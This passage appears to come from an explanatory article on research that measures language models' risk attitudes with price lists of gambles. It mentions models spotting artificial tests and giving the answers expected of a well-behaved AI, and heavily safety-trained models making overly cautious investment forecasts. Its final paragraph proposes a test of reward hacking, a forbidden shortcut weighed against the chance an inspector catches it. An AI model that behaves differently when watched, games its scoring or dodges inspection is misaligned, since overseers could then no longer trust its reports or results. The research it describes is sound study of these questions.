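Passing that test would show a model's stated choices, but Mikaelson and colleagues are cautious about inferring more. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026) and Gu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents carrying out tasks. They also note that models can often detect artificial tests, and a coin flip for tokens is obviously artificial. A model that detects the test may give the answers expected of a well-behaved AI.

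The gambles also differ from the decisions that worry safety researchers. Nearly all the certainty-equivalent lists given to models use even odds, whereas a dangerous decision might involve a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Human experiments give good reason to expect different behaviour at such odds, because people who are cautious about even chances often overweight rare events. Mikaelson and colleagues say their method can be adapted to other odds.

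Some evidence connects risk attitudes to other kinds of output. Ouyang and colleagues had models read transcripts of company executives discussing results with investors, then forecast how much each company would invest. Light safety training could make the forecasts more accurate, but heavily trained models predicted too little investment. The task didn't ask the models to take any risk, yet their caution seems to have affected the forecasts. Together with Zhu and colleagues' results on everyday activities, this suggests that the risk attitudes measured by price lists also appear in other tasks, although forecasts and risk ratings are both still answers to questions.

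Mikaelson and colleagues plan to study whether their risk profiles of models predict conduct such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. A direct test could give an agent a programming task that it can finish by a slow, reliable method or by a forbidden shortcut that an inspector might catch. The experimenter would vary the chance of being caught and compare each model's behaviour with its certainty equivalents. Some models would refuse the shortcut whatever the chance of being caught, because it breaks a rule, so their certainty equivalents would be irrelevant. Among the rest, those that give up the most expected value on a price list should be the first to abandon the shortcut as the chance of being caught rises.
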